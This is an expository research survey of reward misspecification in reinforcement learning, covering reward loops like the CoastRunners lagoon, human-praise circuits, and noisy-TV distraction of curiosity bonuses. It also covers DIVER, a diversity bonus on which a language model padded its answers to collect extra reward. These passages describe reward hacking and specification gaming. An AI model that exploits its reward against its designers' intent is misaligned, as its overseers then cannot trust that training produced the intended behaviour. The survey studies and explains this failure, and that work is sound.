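Suppose reaching the goal earns 20 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. A full round then takes 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of 1 instead of −1. A full round now earns 21, or about 0.21 per step, but an agent that stays in the intermediate state earns 1 at every step. The best policy under the mistaken reward is therefore to stay there forever. Under the true reward, that policy earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

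Marklund and colleagues attribute this to an environment in which the agent can reach the goal only rarely but can occupy the intermediate state any number of times. CoastRunners is similar, because a boat finishes a race once but can hit the same targets repeatedly.

Better learning algorithms do not help with this kind of mistake. They may free an agent that is stuck, but Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good algorithm can find intricate solutions that a weaker one would miss and that are far from what the designer intended. The designer has to change the reward, and the obvious change may not be enough. In the invented race, the 500 points for finishing make it best to circle for a minute and then finish. A designer who wants a fast race must also subtract points for time. Each lap of the lagoon earns 30 points in 10 seconds, so with a penalty of more than 3 points per second,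 every lap lowers the total score.

### When "abandoned" is the right word

An agent might first learn to finish the race and later stop finishing it. This could have happened in CoastRunners, where the targets might well have led the agent along the course before it discovered the lagoon. If so, it would be accurate to say that the agent "abandoned the race". Someone who had saved copies of the agent throughout training could check by running them all to see whether the early ones finish.

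A boat that finished the race at first and circled later would not necessarily have changed its goal. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned by playing against itself. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver, one of its creators, recalls that the program rediscovered corner sequences that human players had developed over centuries, then discarded some of them in favour of its own. AlphaGo Zero was trained to win throughout, and had found better ways to do it. The boat would likewise have found a better way to score. The case that its goal changed is stronger if finishing still earns more than circling, because an agent that drifts into the lagoon has then lost something it was trained to do.

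"Abandoned" can also be the right word if the agent represents the designers' goal and acts against it. For example, an agent might have read the instruction to finish the race and be able to predict correctly that its designers would object to circling, but circle because training rewarded points. The goal would then not exist only in the designers' heads, and it would be fair to say that the agent disregarded its instructions. That wouldn't settle whether finishing was ever the agent's own goal, since an agent can know what somebody wants without wanting it too. There is no evidence that the boat's agent knew what its designers wanted.

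### How experts design rewards

If the specification is often at fault, people who design rewards should make mistakes even in simple tasks. Booth, Knox and colleagues tested this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. They then asked 30 people with experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, to spend an hour training an agent in a small grid world.

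The grid has food in one corner and water in another. The agent should avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it cannot eat while thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

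Any of the available algorithms could have learned the task from a reward of 1 whenever the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise, yet 97% of the participants added shaping. Booth and colleagues checked the submitted rewards by computing the best policy for each one, so a failure could not be explained by the agent getting stuck during learning or keeping an old habit. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right policy when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16, or 53%, failed to specify the task.

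One participant assigned a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the values seem to rank the four conditions sensibly. The agent keeps collecting 0.3 at the water, while going to the food risks becoming thirsty on the way. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants chose rewards by rating how good each condition was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. OpenAI took its reward from a game instead of writing one, but the points in the lagoon added up in the same way.

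Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of the participants they could assess (15 of 22) had fitted their reward too closely to a particular algorithm or its settings. Each of these participants had tried and rejected a reward that did clearly better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. "Clearly better" meant an average of only four more steps without hunger per 200-step episode, so this result is weaker than the one about faulty rewards. But a larger computer experiment supports it. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents did the task, and changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking.

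This was one small task with a one-hour limit, and the exact percentages may not carry over to other work. It was easier than most real tasks in one respect, because the participants knew exactly how success would be measured. Knox and colleagues found comparable mistakes in published research on self-driving cars. For nine reward functions, they compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven gave the car that crashes a higher return.

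They found no blatant loops in this research and suggest that trial and error may be the reason. A designer who sees a car driving in circles will change the reward. A preference for crashing over staying parked is harder to notice, and may be discovered only when someone calculates the returns.

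## Trainers whose praise creates reward loops

Designers can work out in advance what a loop would earn if they write the reward function, but not if the reward comes from a person who watches the agent and presses a button to praise or punish it. Researchers developed this kind of training so that people who cannot program could teach an agent, much as they would teach a dog. Most people who try it unintentionally create positive reward cycles.

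### Praise for the next step

A reinforcement learning algorithm treats a reward as a response to what the agent has just done. To test whether people use rewards that way, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal of the MIT Media Lab had them teach a simulated robot a cooking task. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* reports that people also gave rewards to guide what the robot did next. According to *Sophie's Kitchen*, a Media Lab summary of the project, they were encouraging actions the robot seemed likely to take.

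The algorithm credits a reward to what the robot has just done, even when the person meant to encourage what it does next. Suppose the robot wanders away from the oven and then turns to face it. A person who hopes it will come back presses the reward button. The algorithm credits the turn, and perhaps the wandering too, so the robot learns that leaving brings a reward. When Thomaz and Breazeal changed the robot so that it could also take guidance, it learned better on several measures. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues note in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that a separate button for encouragement also made people less inclined to use the reward button to encourage the robot.

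People also praise more than they punish. Thomaz and Breazeal (2008) found that 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative feedback in the first quarter of the session, when the robot generally performed worst. Over the whole session, 69.8% of feedback was positive. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal suggest in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006) that people may be trying to motivate the robot.

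Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found the same tendency in two of their earlier experiments. Of 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the trainers gave more praise than punishment even though their agents could not clear ten lines in a game of Tetris.

### The positive circuits problem

Knox and Stone point out that if most feedback is positive, a task that ends when the agent reaches a goal is likely to contain at least one positive reward cycle. They call this the "positive circuits" problem. The first reward for the bicycle had the same flaw, but here the reward comes from the trainer's feedback instead of a written function.

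In their example, a circuit earns an average of 0.5 per step and the discount factor is 0.99. An agent that stays on it for ever collects

0.5 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50

Reaching the goal ends the episode and all further reward, so the agent will prefer the route to the goal only if it is worth more than 50. Without discounting, the circuit's total reward is infinite, so no finite reward at the goal is large enough.

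As in the corridor, the discount factor makes a large difference. Suppose a trainer presses a button to give a reward of 1 for each step towards the goal and gives nothing for a step back. An agent next to the goal can step in and earn 1, or it can step back and return forever. The loop is worth γ/(1 − γ²), which is 0 at γ = 0, about 1.4 at γ = 0.7, 4.7 at γ = 0.9 and 49.7 at γ = 0.99. The trainer could make reaching the goal worth more than the loop by pressing the button twice there at γ = 0.7, but would need about fifty presses at γ = 0.99.

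An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0 counts only the reward for its next action. It goes forward at each point because that earns more praise than going back, and it doesn't count the praise it could earn again after stepping back. The trainer's feedback therefore acts as a label on each action, which is how many people seem to use it. Knox and Stone found that nearly all earlier researchers had chosen low discount factors for human rewards, apparently without anyone noticing the pattern.

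Short-sightedness has a cost. The trainer has to teach the right action for every situation, because the agent cannot work back from the goal to the steps that lead there. (Short-sighted training of language models involves a similar trade-off.)

### The mountain car and the thirsty robot

Knox and Stone tested the effect of discounting on two tasks. In the mountain car task, a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to reach the top of one. Nineteen people had already trained cars that acted on immediate reward alone. Knox and Stone used each person's feedback to build a model that predicted how that person would reward any action. They then held these models fixed and used them to train new agents at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1, for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps each.

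At γ = 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible result, with the car still short of the hilltop when time ran out. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet every model gave the car more reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the undiscounted cars, and all five were going round in circuits. The undiscounted agents had often done well early in training, then got worse at the task as they learned to collect more reward.

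These trainers had been teaching short-sighted cars, and they might have given different feedback to a far-sighted one. In their next experiment, Knox and Stone therefore had people recruited online train agents that already used the discount factor being tested. The trainers had to teach a robot frog to find water in a 30-cell maze, where the shortest route took 19 moves. One key gave a reward of 1 and another a reward of −1, and pressing faster gave stronger feedback.

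The robot knew the layout of the maze and recalculated its plan about 40 times between moves, so it nearly always followed the best policy for the rewards it expected. If it circled, the reward was the cause, whereas the bicycle agent may have circled because it hadn't found the best policy.

Performance fell as the discount factor rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.9 was statistically significant, but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not, and each group had only seven to ten people. Knox and Stone found at least one positive circuit in the feedback of 35 of the 42 trainers. Within each group, every robot that never found the water had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than any robot that did.

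A trainer can avoid the problem by punishing everything the robot does. The robot then does best by going to the water as soon as possible to end the episode. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group said afterwards that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. But constant punishment works only if reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode. In a later experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit closer to the start than the water, and a robot that expects punishment at every step has good reason to head for the pit.

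### When the goal is not the end

Knox and Stone then changed only what happened when the robot reached the water. It now went back to the start and carried on, and its calculations included no break between episodes. Success no longer fell as the discount factor γ rose, as long as γ stayed below 1, and the group at γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success.

Suppose again that a trainer gives 1 for every correct step and nothing for a step back. At γ = 0.99, if the episode ends at the water, the 19-step route is worth about 17 and shuttling back and forth is worth about 50. If the robot can start again after reaching the water, repeating the route earns 1 at every step and is worth 100, while shuttling is still worth about 50. More generally, in a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, so their ranking stays the same. When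 episodes end at the goal, a positive c favours policies that take longer.

This repairs the behaviour, but it does not show that the robot values the water itself. In the example, reaching the water is worthwhile because it returns the robot to the start of a route full of praise. The trainer meant the praise to guide the robot to the water, but the water has become a means of getting more praise.

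Two further tests show how much the robots had learned beyond a fixed route. Knox and Stone took the successfully trained robots and started them from ten cells off the best path. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 robots reached the water from every one of them. Then Knox and Stone blocked the best path two cells below the water. Nine of the 19 robots found another way, against one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. For those nine, the usual path was evidently an instrumental end, since they gave it up when it stopped leading anywhere. The short-sighted robots had only a reinforced policy, which was no help once the path was closed. (The groups may also have differed in how much of the maze they had explored.)

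Removing the end of the episode was enough only because the robot could plan over the whole maze. Knox and Stone also tried an algorithm that mostly considered nearby cells, as algorithms for larger problems usually must. With it, the robot took an average of 272 steps to first reach the water, compared with 93 for the full planner. They suspect that praise was again responsible, because it gave visited places a positive value while unexplored ones had a value of zero, so the robot kept returning to familiar ground.

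### Feedback as income or as evidence

All these learners treat praise as something to collect. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) argues that people do not intend it that way. When parents give a toddler sweets for using the toilet, they hope the child will conclude that using the toilet is correct, not that it is a good way to get sweets.

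Ho and colleagues compared two models of a learner. The maximising learner adds up feedback as ordinary reinforcement learning does, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total. The interpreting learner assumes that the teacher has a target policy in mind and treats each piece of feedback as evidence about it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a candidate policy π\* after some feedback is proportional to its initial probability multiplied by how likely that feedback would be if π\* were the target:

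P(π\* | feedback) ∝ P(π\*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π\*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π\*) × …

Here f₁ is the feedback on action a₁ in state s₁, and so on. The trainer is more likely to praise an action that matches the target policy and to punish one that does not. In the version Ho and colleagues used in their later experiments, feedback ranges from −1 to 1, and feedback f multiplies the odds that the action was correct by e^(2f). A treat worth 1 multiplies them by about 7.4, praise worth 0.5 multiplies them by about 2.7, and silence leaves them unchanged.

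Praising the same step a second time makes this learner more confident that the step is right but gives the learner no reason to go back and repeat it, so a loop of praise is harmless to it.

Ho and colleagues devised a task on a three-by-three grid to test which kind of learner people's feedback suits. A dog starts in the bottom left corner and should reach the house in the top right by going up twice and then right twice. The other four squares are a garden, which it should avoid. In the first experiment, 39 people each watched 24 separate dogs take one step each, together covering every possible move. After each step, the person chose a response on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats, with scolding, nothing and praise in between.

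Of the 39 people, 36 produced at least one positive reward cycle. Ho and colleagues also asked each person which sequences of rewards and punishments a dog would prefer to nothing, so they did not have to assume how many punishments cancel out a reward. They counted a loop through the garden only if that person's own answers implied that the dog would like it. In one such loop, the dog goes most of the way to the house, then down through the garden and back to the start. People's feedback for those six steps added up to +1.20 on average, although two of the steps went into the flowers.

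Praise and scolding are ordinary ways of communicating, so the labels on the scale might have prompted people to send messages. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 new people. Half could give only physical responses (a shock, a tap, a rub or a biscuit) and half could use only words. The results were almost the same, with 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group creating loops.

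### Trainers who kept paying for the loop

People might reward every step at first and stop once the learner has improved, as trainers do when they phase out treats. Experiment 2 tested this by having people teach a single dog over several "days". The dog followed a script, so it improved whatever they did. On one of the last days, it walked the six-step loop. After two days of perfect behaviour, the loop still earned an average of +0.67. In a version with seven perfect days, it earned +0.19, which was not reliably different from zero.

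The trainers had thus become less generous, and this loop no longer clearly gave the dog a net reward. But they were still rewarding the intermediate steps, so the dog might have gained by going back and forth along the path, which the script never made it do. The experiment doesn't show whether people would eventually have removed every loop.

Experiment 3 was a harder test because the dog now learned from the feedback and could exploit it. Across three versions, 540 people each trained either a maximising or an interpreting learner for ten days of up to ten steps each. They were promised a bonus that depended on how well the learner later did alone. In one version, the learner was a four-year-old boy with muddy shoes who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet.

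Trainers taught all the learners to keep to the path, but only the interpreting learners reliably finished the task. The maximising ones went back and forth collecting praise, although they were capable of learning the task. In simulations, a teacher that gave a high reward for entering the house and punished stepping backwards or into the garden successfully taught every type of learner.

The trainers did not correct their feedback when the learner exploited it. Rewards for the intermediate steps fell slightly over the ten days, but no faster for maximising learners than for interpreting ones. In the first version, trainers gave somewhat larger rewards to the learners that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting those rewards. As with the undiscounted cars, this skill made the learners harder to teach, and they did worse at the task in all three versions than those that learned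 by trial and error.

Knox and Stone's results seem different because most trainers in their high-discount groups gave more punishment than praise. Some of these trainers were probably adapting, but a robot that goes in circles also does more that deserves punishment, so the balance can shift even if the trainer's habits stay the same. Ho and colleagues better tested whether people change their approach by comparing rewards for the same correct steps. However, their trainers saw at most 100 steps and might have adapted with more time.

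The same kind of feedback therefore taught one learner the route and another a loop. Whether a learner comes to pursue praise for an intermediate step depends on how it uses the praise, as well as on what the trainer gives. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, describe a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. The student keeps writing them after the praise stops and comes to find them satisfying. A learner that wanted only the praise should eventually stop. Persistence alone does not prove that the student took the praise as information, since a habit would also last for a while, but the student's satisfaction is a sign that writing such sentences has become an end in itself.

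Cederborg and colleagues built a learner for the game Pac-Man that treats human feedback as evidence of whether an action is good. It assumes that each judgement is right 70% of the time. If an action has received one more "correct" than "bad", the probability that it is good is 0.7. With two more, the probability is about 0.84, and with three more, about 0.93. Further praise brings the probability closer to 1 but is never counted as reward. The learner combines this probability with what it learns from the game's score.

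Feedback from 26 people raised the learner's average score on one board from 354 without a teacher to 413. A simulated teacher that knew a winning strategy raised it only to 372, probably because that teacher also criticised good moves that belonged to other winning strategies. The game score already defined the task for this learner, so the result shows that imperfect human judgements can be useful, but not that they could define the goal by themselves.

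### What the trainers meant

Ho and colleagues infer from the loops that people use rewards to communicate. The loops show that people's feedback was badly designed for a far-sighted maximiser, but they do not show that people were not trying to motivate the dog, because someone can intend an incentive and miscalculate it. Many of the people Booth and colleagues tested made that mistake despite their experience of reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that even experts commonly create reward cycles by mistake.

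People may also have assumed that the dog was short-sighted. An agent that maximises only immediate reward (γ = 0) still learns the route from someone who praises each correct step and scolds each wrong one. A trainer who believes that dogs repeat whatever has just earned a biscuit would therefore give the same feedback as a trainer who wants to communicate with the dog. The loops persisted in Experiment 3 even though the trainers could watch the dog fail, which is evidence against a simple mistake. But the trainers could have seen that something was wrong without realising that their own praise was the cause.

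The trainers also used different methods. Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 people in the first experiment by their patterns of feedback. Fifteen rewarded correct actions and punished incorrect ones, as the communication theory predicts. Another 16 rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path square, even when it was walking away from the house, and punished it for entering the garden. The remaining eight fell into smaller groups.

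Most of the 16 had understood the task, since 11 mentioned the house when describing what the dog should learn. Ho and colleagues suggest that they may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it to go home, or relying on it to tell the path from the garden. Either way, their praise would have communicated "this place is allowed" rather than "this step is correct". A learner that treated the praise as approval of each step would conclude that walking away from the house was also right. The interpreting learner therefore needs the right theory of its teacher, and the one Ho and colleagues gave it would have been wrong for this group.

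An experimenter could separate some of these explanations by telling trainers that the dog plans ahead and wants as many biscuits as it can get, then asking them to predict its route under their own feedback. Trainers who expected it to go straight home would have miscalculated. If trainers predicted the loop and still praised every step, that would be the clearest evidence that they meant their praise as communication.

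## Curiosity bonuses and the noisy television

A designer who rewards an agent for cycling towards a destination has to know where the destination is, and a trainer with a reward button has to recognise a good step. For many tasks, nobody has that knowledge. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a pyramid full of traps, and even a perfect player takes hundreds of steps between some rewards. Designers of agents for such tasks often add an exploration bonus, which rewards novelty, surprise or diversity wherever the agent finds it.

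Training on curiosity alone works surprisingly often. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents this way in 54 environments and used the game scores only to evaluate them. Depending on the version, the agents outscored random play in 70% or 75% of the 48 Atari games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, running out of lives restores the original wall, which the agent has seen many times, so an agent rewarded for surprises learns to keep the ball in play. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers put new sights along the route to success, so seeking novelty and playing well tend to coincide.

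### How designers measure novelty

The simplest bonus depends on n(s), the number of times the agent has visited state s:

bonus = 1/n(s) or 1/√n(s)

Under a count-based bonus, the fourth visit to a state earns a quarter or a half as much as the first, depending on the formula. Plain counting fails when the agent observes images, because it rarely sees exactly the same image twice.

Another approach is to train a separate network to predict what the agent will see next and to reward the agent for the network's errors, which are large in unfamiliar places and shrink with experience. Predicting every pixel is a poor choice. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves in a breeze, whose positions are nearly impossible to predict and make no difference to the agent. They used a network that compresses each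 image s into a list of numbers, φ(s). It learns to do this by guessing which action the agent took between two consecutive images, so it has no reason to keep details, such as leaves, that do not help with the guess. A further network predicts the next features, φ̂(s′), from the current features and the action. The bonus is its squared error, scaled by a constant η:

bonus = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

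Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, did without predicting the future. Their method uses a network f with random weights that never change, and trains a network f̂ to reproduce its output on the images the agent sees:

bonus = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

The output of f has no meaning in itself. But f̂ matches f more closely on images like those it has trained on, so a large error indicates that the image is unfamiliar.

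### A room and a random screen

Suppose an agent's reward is the squared error of its predictions. Each visit to a certain room halves the error, so the agent earns 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and never more than 2 in total. The agent can also watch a screen with a single pixel that turns black (0) or white (1) at random. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5, so the agent earns 0.25 at every step however long it has watched. From the fourth visit onwards, the agent earns less in the room than at the screen. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, watching the screen forever is worth 0.25/(1 − 0.99) = 25.

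Designers usually give the bonus a small weight. With a weight of 0.01, watching the screen forever is worth 0.25, and an agent that knows the way to a goal worth 1 should leave if the goal is within about 138 steps, since 0.99¹³⁸ is about 0.25. But the designer added the bonus to help agents that have not yet found the goal, and they have no such reason to leave.

Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. Burda and colleagues point out that the error can also stay high without true randomness, if the prediction network is too weak or the environment is partly hidden.

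### The television in the maze

They did not see the problem in their game experiments, so they built an environment to produce it. The agent started in one room of a nine-room maze, with the goal in the farthest room. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Agents without a curiosity bonus never found the goal, while agents with one usually learned to reach it every time.

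Burda and colleagues then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. They compared agents with and without the television. The agents' predictions used either features learned by guessing the agent's action or features from a fixed random network. Their learning curves show that the television slowed learning "drastically" with both kinds of features, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if trained for long enough.

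The damage can be much smaller. In another maze, *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared random network distillation with a method that trains an agent to reach a given goal. The agents with the novelty bonus spent two to four times as long as the others in the room with the television, but it lowered their success rate by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the others. The novelty-bonus agents also visited 91% of the possible states, compared with 36% for the others. This doesn't necessarily mean they explored better, because the television had added many of those states.

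### Montezuma's Revenge

Agents trained with random network distillation averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge at the end of training, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run visited all 24 and completed the level once.

An agent that instead earned a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation scored 400. The experimenters had made the game repeat the previous action at random to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. Near the boundary between two rooms, this agent therefore could not predict which room it would be in next, and it ended up going back and forth between them. Random network distillation removes this source of error because f always gives the same output for the same image, so f̂ has no random outcome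 to predict.

Burda and colleagues also estimated the value of the bonus separately from the value of the game's points, which let them discount the two differently. Raising the discount factor for the points from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved performance. Raising it for the bonus as well made performance worse, much as a high discount factor hurt the agents that Knox and Stone trained on human praise.

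Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept playing with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a rolling skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues call this "dancing with skulls". They suggest that these moments stay novel for longer because they are hard to reach and survive, so the agent's past experience contains few of them.

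The bonus was also too weak to teach the agent to save keys for later. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. Two of the doors block the way to the last room, so the agent has to save two keys for them by leaving two easier doors shut, although opening those would earn points immediately. The novelty bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for those points, and the agent saved them only rarely, by accident.

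Televisions can also distract agents trained with random network distillation. If a television has ten still pictures, the predictor network f̂ can learn them all and the bonus fades. Static almost never shows the same image twice, so watching it can keep earning a bonus. In *Beyond Surprise*, a 2023 paper, the agent carried a television through a maze and could watch it at any time. Watching it earned the agent larger bonuses than anything else it did.

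### Remedies and their gaps

One remedy, which Pathak and colleagues credit to Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991, is to reward the agent for learning progress instead of error. In the example above, the agent would earn 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on for the successive drops in error in the room, and nothing at the screen. But progress is hard to measure because a program has to distinguish real improvement from a run of easy images. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure it.

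A related method estimates how much of the prediction error is noise and discounts that part. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) tested this in small grid worlds where one action filled about half of the agent's view with random values. The noise made an ordinary prediction-error agent visit far fewer states but hardly affected the agent with the correction. *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (2024) found that an agent curious about its model's hidden states could also resist distraction by walls that changed colour at random better than one driven by prediction error. With these methods, an agent may give up too early on something difficult but learnable because it looks like noise at first.

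To address this problem, Pathak and colleagues rewarded surprises only about things the agent can influence or that can affect it. When they replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise, their agent still solved the maze every time, while an agent that predicted pixels did much worse. This remedy fails for the channel button in the later maze. The network needs the picture on the television to infer that the agent has just changed the channel, so the picture becomes part of the features. The agent still cannot predict what comes on, even though it caused the change.

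A memory of earlier surprises can also help, because a surprise that resembles many others is not very novel. *Beyond Surprise* added such a memory to random network distillation. In the maze with the portable television, this was the only bonus method that outperformed an agent without a bonus, and it did so moderately (0.9 against 0.85). The agent still got its largest bonuses from the television.

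The designer can also fade out the bonus, for instance by multiplying it by a number that falls steadily to zero, so that the agent maximises only the task reward late in training. But if the bonus runs out before the agent has found the task reward, the agent faces the original exploration problem again. If the bonus lasts too long, there may be little training left in which to unlearn the detours.

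### Potentials that depend on the past

Ordinary potential-based shaping cannot reproduce these bonuses because it gives each state a fixed score, so the same step always earns the same shaping reward. In the four-cell corridor, a visit-count bonus of 1/n(s) is 1 the first time the agent steps from cell 1 to cell 2 and 1/2 the second time.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, let the agent collect its bonuses as usual and subtract them all on the last step of the episode. If it has earned 1, 0.5 and 0.25, then 1.75 is subtracted on the last step (or more with discounting, to make up for the delay). The bonuses then add up to zero whatever the agent does, so they cannot change which policy is best. The method works for any bonus that does not depend on the agent's future actions. Forbes and colleagues consider the delay an advantage, because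 an agent takes a long time to discover that the bonus is worthless and explores in the meantime.

This repair worked in small grid worlds. But in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that neither this repair nor fading out the bonus did better than plain random network distillation in Montezuma's Revenge. They proposed adjusting the bonus only where it would change which action is best, and this improved on the plain bonus. But this requires knowing which action would be best without the bonus, and in practice the method relies on the agent's own estimates, which can be wrong.

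Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, instead define the potential over the agent's whole history h, which includes everything it has seen and done during training:

F = γΦ(h′) − Φ(h)

Here h′ is the history one step later. They prove that this leaves the best learning strategy unchanged for an agent that plans its own exploration. For ordinary agents, which only look for a good policy, they also require that the potential has an upper limit and never falls. From some point in training onwards, the potential can then rise only negligibly, so the bonus can make only a negligible difference between policies.

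One of their examples has 100 levers, of which one gives a reward of 10. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. After k levers, trying a new one gives a bonus of 0.9(k + 1) − k and repeating an old one gives 0.9k − k, so a new lever gives 0.9 more immediately. The higher potential then lowers the bonus by 0.1 at every later step, and after discounting these reductions total exactly 0.9, which cancels the initial gain. Agents given the bonus tried more levers than agents without it and still settled on the right one.

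Lidayan and colleagues compared this with a bonus of ten times the entropy of the last ten pulls, a measure of how varied they were. With this bonus, alternating between the right lever and one other earns about 12 per pull, 5 from the lever and 7 from the bonus (using natural logarithms), while pulling only the right lever earns 10. Agents given this bonus never stopped switching between the right lever and others.

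The same paper rebuilds the curiosity bonus from two potentials. The first is an ordinary potential that is higher for states a fixed model rates as unfamiliar. The second is history-based and records the best accuracy the prediction network has reached on a fixed set of examples. Watching television cannot raise that accuracy indefinitely, and staying in a state with a high potential earns nothing extra in the long run. This is close to Schmidhuber's idea, but the running record makes progress easier to measure. The designer still has to choose the examples and refresh them as the agent moves on, because progress on old examples eventually stops.

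### Diversity bonuses for language models

A language model learning to solve mathematics problems faces a similar search problem, because it usually receives a reward only for the final answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists intrinsic motivation, the usual name for such bonuses, among the main ways to make language models explore.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, describe one such method, called DIVER. The model writes eight answers to each problem and earns 1 for each correct one. DIVER adds a bonus for answers that differ from the other seven. One version measures how little the wording overlaps. Another measures the share of an answer's formulas that appear in none of the others. If d is this diversity score, an answer earns

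reward = 1 + λ × min(d, σ) if it is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

The cap σ limits the bonus, and the weight λ falls during training. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the best version of DIVER averaged 43.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.8 for the best of the other exploration methods that Hu and colleagues tested. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, it averaged 58.8 against 56.0.

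The bonus had to be limited to correct answers. When Hu and colleagues also gave it for wrong answers, the model wrote longer and longer responses, which increased its diversity bonus, and its test results fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor.

Hu and colleagues present their bonus as potential-based and conclude that it leaves the best policies unchanged. That argument fails for the reason Grześ gave. Summed over an answer of T tokens, the bonus comes to γ^T d(answer), which depends on the answer. If the final potential were set to zero, as Grześ proposed, the bonus would sum to zero.

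The rule about correct answers protects the task. Since a correct answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a model that can always answer correctly still gets the most reward by doing so. A less reliable model may earn more by giving up some accuracy. If the largest possible bonus is 0.2, a familiar method that is right 95% of the time and gets no bonus earns an average of 0.95, while an unusual method that is right 85% of the time and gets the full bonus earns an average of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02.

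The small weight λ also gives less protection than it seems to. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's spread. When all eight answers are correct, their rewards differ only because of diversity, and the division cancels λ. The model then learns from diversity at full strength for any nonzero λ, however small. This may do no harm on easy problems, since every answer in the group is already right.

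### Can curiosity last?

A novelty bonus gives an agent no lasting reason to pursue any particular thing. Agents trained with random network distillation and no game rewards sometimes collected keys and other objects, but they had no incentive to continue once this became repetitive.

Novelty in general could still be a final end, with the agent moving on from each discovery to the next. An experiment with the game Super Mario Bros. is some evidence against this. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level with no reward except curiosity. When they ran it unchanged on the third level, it covered an average distance of 319. They then let it continue training there, again on curiosity alone, and the average fell to 98. The agent had got stuck at a difficult point where it had already seen everything within reach, so the bonus was close to zero, and its skills slowly decayed. Pathak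 and colleagues compare this to boredom. It looks more like the loss of a habit, because an agent that valued novelty for its own sake would have had reason to keep the skills that led to it. (It could not have known, however, that there was more of the level beyond the obstacle.)

What such a policy can pursue is also limited because, as in the bicycle example, the reward, here the prediction error, is not one of its inputs. A policy without memory responds to a given image the same way on the first visit and the hundredth. If training stops, it may still head for the kinds of places that used to be new, such as doorways and dark corridors, but it cannot tell whether they are new now. The agent seeks novelty in a fuller sense only if the prediction network and continuing training count as part of it.

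A curiosity bonus usually fades as the agent learns, but a television showing static can keep it high forever without teaching the agent anything. A diversity bonus can also last indefinitely. DIVER compares each answer with others written at the same time, so a model can earn the bonus as easily in the thousandth round as in the first, and the designer has to fade it out by hand. One could then keep training the model on correctness alone and see whether its answers stay varied. If they became uniform wherever a single method works best, variety was at most a means to an end. It would have become a habit or an end in itself if the model kept varying its answers even when that made more of them wrong.

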